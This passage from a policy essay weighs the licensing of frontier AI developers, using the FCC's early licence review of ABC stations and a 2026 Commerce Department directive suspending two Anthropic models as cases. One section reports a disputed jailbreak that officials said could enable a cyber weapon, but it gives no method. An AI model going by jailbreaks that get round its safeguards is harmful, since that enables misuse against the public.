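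For the developer at 6%, the letter demanding a correction plan could also serve as this notice. But the company might argue that it complies by reaching 10% in the next quarter, even if it never makes up the past year's shortfall. Congress should specify that a company complies only when it has also delivered the make-up hours.

The company might also argue that the bar on new training runs is a partial suspension and so requires notice. The regulator's best answer would be that the company accepted the bar as a term of its original licence. The argument would matter less if the regulator had warned the company after the first weak quarter.

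Section 558(c) also protects a company at renewal. If the company submits a complete application on time, its licence for a continuing activity does not expire until the agency makes its final decision. A licence to operate as a developer should count as one for a continuing activity, but permission for a single training run might not. The regulator therefore can't shut a company down by not answering its application, but the company can keep training throughout a long dispute. During that time it would still owe the old 10% share, but not a higher share planned for the next term.

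### Threats to broadcast licences

In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, suggested that stations risked their licences by airing *Jimmy Kimmel Live!*, after Kimmel accused supporters of President Trump of exploiting the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. Nexstar, which had 32 ABC stations, and Sinclair both dropped the programme, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FCC’s Carr threatens TV broadcast licenses over news coverage*. Both restored it later that month. In March 2026 Carr warned broadcasters to "correct course" before their licence renewals, in a post that included Trump's complaint about coverage of strikes on Iran.

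On 28 April 2026, the FCC's Media Bureau turned the threat into a formal proceeding by ordering ABC's eight stations to apply for licence renewal by 28 May, according to TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026). The reviews were not due until October 2028, according to Mediaite's *‘Licenses Are Not Sacred Cows’*. The FCC's stated reason was an investigation into diversity policies at Disney, ABC's owner. But the order came a day after Trump and his wife called for ABC to fire Kimmel over a joke, and it was the first of its kind against a major broadcaster in 50 years, according to Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026).

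FCC chairman Brendan Carr defended the agency's actions against ABC by citing the old bargain that gives broadcasters free airwaves in return for public service (Noveck, 2026, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*). That bargain largely leaves open which programmes a station must carry. In July, Carr extended it to ABC's decision not to air a presidential address, according to Reason's *Brendan Carr says ABC's refusal to air a Trump speech could affect* (2026).

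ABC and Disney sued in August. The judge declined to hold a hearing by 25 August on their request for an emergency order (Jacobson, *Does Denial Of ABC's Expedited Hearing Ask Aid FCC Fight?*, 2026). On 25 November, 211 days after the FCC's order, Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the early review on free speech grounds (Associated Press, *Judge Blocks FCC From Early License Review for ABC*, 2026). She found that ABC would probably prove retaliation, and she did not believe the FCC's explanation (Laughing Place, *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses*). Her order also forbids the FCC to send these early renewals to a formal hearing (Mohan, *Federal Judge Temporarily Halts FCC Move*, 2026).

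The ruling is preliminary and narrow. Holmes reports in *Judge Deals Blow to FCC's Push for Early Renewal* that AliKhan refused to ban informal threats in general because she considered ABC's proposed wording too vague. The FCC called the injunction wrong on the facts and the law. Butts (2026) covers Carr's response in *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*.

No ABC station lost its licence, and Awful Announcing's *FCC files 'early-renewal order' threatening Disney/ABC's broadcast licenses* (2026) had called that outcome unlikely from the start. But the judge found that the threat had changed what ABC broadcast. Kimmel, for instance, put an interview with a Senate candidate on YouTube instead of television. A threat that would not make a company meet a research quota can still make a broadcaster drop an interview, because dropping it is much easier than fighting for a licence.

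An AI developer could be easier to pressure than a broadcast network. The FCC licenses stations rather than networks, so Carr had to put pressure on ABC's programmes through the stations that carried them. Under the proposed AI licences, the company that decides how a model answers would hold the licence, so a regulator could pressure it directly.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter gave no specific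 details of the security concern.

The dispute was over a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws, which other companies' public models could also find.

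The letter used a power in export control law that lets the Commerce Department tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often used this power for chips sold to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers items that might reach military intelligence users in listed countries, such as China and Russia. The second ground fits poorly because the order covered every foreign national, including those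 from allied countries.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if the technology was not transferred. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, notes that a user sees the model's answers but not its weights or code. The government could reply that customers can use those answers for distillation. But under the export rules, releasing ordinary machine-readable software to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

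No court settled the question. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government allowed some trusted US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the return of general access to 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

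In return, Anthropic agreed to detect security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases for future models, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. An official could ask for a safety research share in a similar settlement. Competitors would not have to meet it, and outsiders might never learn the terms.

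The evidence of political motive is weaker than in ABC's case. Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration over military use of its models. EFF, a digital rights group, recounts that the government had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and that a court had temporarily blocked the resulting sanctions. CEPA, a policy institute, notes that the US and UK governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. But no judge ruled on the motive for the June letter, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month, which makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic was the only reason for the letter.

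### Which safeguards would have mattered?

Section 558(c) would have given ABC and Anthropic little protection. The FCC ordered ABC's stations to apply early for renewal, which is not a withdrawal, and they kept their licences while it considered the applications. Anthropic had no licence to lose, because it didn't need one until the letter required it. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code also exempts export controls from section 558(c) and from the usual rules on judicial review. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, found that a similar exemption in the previous export law made licensing decisions final and unreviewable. A company can generally still bring a constitutional claim, but that route is slower and narrower.

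War on the Rocks proposes stronger safeguards on government orders against AI models. The government would need an independently confirmed finding and would have to explain its decision in writing. An order would lapse if officials missed a deadline, and a court could review it.

If these rules had applied, the order could have lapsed after seven days without an independent finding, and Anthropic's customers might have lost one week of service instead of nearly three. The government's internal review was also limited. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies did not review the letter because the law did not require it, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if companies do not follow the voluntary framework.

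ABC's problem was different because the FCC did give a written reason, which the judge later found not credible. The statute would have protected ABC better if it had forbidden early renewal except on listed grounds, such as a proven false report, and required the commissioners to vote publicly first. A court deadline would also have helped. An AI developer that waited 211 days for protection could miss several generations of models.

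A licensing statute would also need to limit how the Commerce Department uses its existing powers, because officials could otherwise bypass the new procedures by sending another export letter. Congress could let them use export controls in an emergency but require them to move the case into the licensing process within a few days.

A research share makes political abuse harder in one respect, since an official has to point to a shortfall in audited chip-hours. But somebody still has to decide what counts as safety research. Suppose the invented developer reports 260 million hours against a duty of 250 million. If a hostile official rejected 40 million of them as capability work, the company would be left with 220 million. That is 12% short of its duty, enough to bar its next large training run.

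An auditor should therefore make the first decision on credit, and the regulator should publish its reasons if it disagrees. While the company appeals, it could deposit the 45 million make-up hours and carry on training, and it would get the hours back if it won. The deposit would tie up $90 million of computing, but that is far less of a threat than a stopped training run.

### Is licensing worth these risks?

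*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, makes one of the best-known arguments for licensing. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a deployed model, and once somebody publishes or steals a model, copies can spread quickly. A penalty after the harm may therefore come too late. The paper recommends safety standards, registration and reporting, and a regulator with power to enforce them. It presents licensing as a more preventive option, suitable only for the riskiest activities.

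Like other arguments for acting before harm occurs, this one supports requiring a licence more strongly than it supports requiring a research share. A research share helps only by funding better ways to find dangerous capabilities.

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether any vulnerability in a model will now let the government switch it off. Rozenshtein sees the June letter as a reason for Congress to write a licensing framework with proper standards and a defined process. He has the better argument on procedure, because the government was able to withhold permission even without a licensing law. But the FCC had a licensing law with renewal standards and hearings, and still used it against ABC, so a framework would reduce the risk of abuse but not remove it.

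### Would licences protect large companies?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, opposed licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), arguing that it would concentrate the market in a few companies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they added that if most applications depend on a handful of models, one flaw can affect all of them.

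The cost of applying is one way this could happen. If lawyers, tests and paperwork cost every applicant $20 million, a start-up with $200 million to spend on research would lose a tenth of it, while the developer with $6 billion of research compute would lose about 0.3%. The research share eases this problem because the start-up is exempt from it, but the start-up would still have to pay the $20 million.

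The risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, is harder to answer. Capture often happens because the agency depends on those companies for information and staff. Several of Anderljung's co-authors worked at leading AI companies, which would have been among the first to need licences. That is a reason to look carefully at who writes the standards, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

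A required research share would give the largest developers more reason to try to capture the regulator. If they persuaded it to count routine product testing as safety research, each might avoid spending hundreds of millions of dollars on new work. A narrow statutory definition of safety research would help, as would publishing decisions on disputed projects so that outside researchers could object. Neither would fully solve the problem, because the people who best understand the work are often the developers' current or former staff.

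### Could an agency do the work?

Neel Guha and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing often assume abilities that the government lacks. A licensing office needs measurable standards and staff who can apply them. AI companies know far more about their models than officials do and can pay specialists far more.

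Kessler said his bureau relies on a separate centre in the Commerce Department to assess AI models. The bureau was also asking to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The increase would pay for inspectors but would not by itself give them the skill to judge a training run.

A share is easier to check than the safety of a model. Officials can compare a company's reported chip-hours with its cloud bills and electricity use, and an auditor can sample projects without predicting how a future model will behave. But checking it adds work for a regulator that must still run safety tests. The requirement could also make it harder for the regulator to recruit, because companies that needed more safety researchers would compete for the same people.

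Funding the regulator is the simpler problem. If each licensee paid a fee equal to 1% of its research duty, the invented developer would pay $5 million a year. Five companies of that size would together pay $25 million, half of what S. 5616 authorised for its whole office. Congress would have to authorise the fee and let the regulator pay technical salaries. The regulator should start with a few large companies and not raise the share until it has enough staff to check the first reports.

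### Would development move elsewhere?

A company could train its models in a country that requires no licence. For the invented developer, the 10% share is $500 million, or 5% of its total compute spending. That alone is unlikely to justify moving data centres and staff, since a new site needs chips, electricity and the host government's consent. A 25% share would be $1.25 billion, or 12.5% of the total, and would make the case for moving much stronger.

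Congress could reduce the incentive to move abroad by requiring a licence to sell a frontier model in the United States as well as to train one there. A company that moved would then have to devote the same share to safety research if it wanted American customers. Its chips would be harder to audit, particularly if the host government refused access. A developer that trained abroad and never sold to Americans would not need a licence, and the US requirement could slightly increase its lead over licensed developers.

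Unpredictable demands may do more damage than a percentage known in advance, as in nuclear power. In June 2026 foreign customers lost access to two models within hours, with no date for the models' return, and Anthropic's foreign researchers lost access to systems they were helping to build.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that licensing can contain AI, because falling costs let more groups train capable models outside the system. Some developers will stay below any compute threshold, though a spending test would still require the largest of them to meet the research share. The objection is much stronger against a licence meant to stop anyone from gaining dangerous capabilities than against a requirement that a few rich companies do more safety research.
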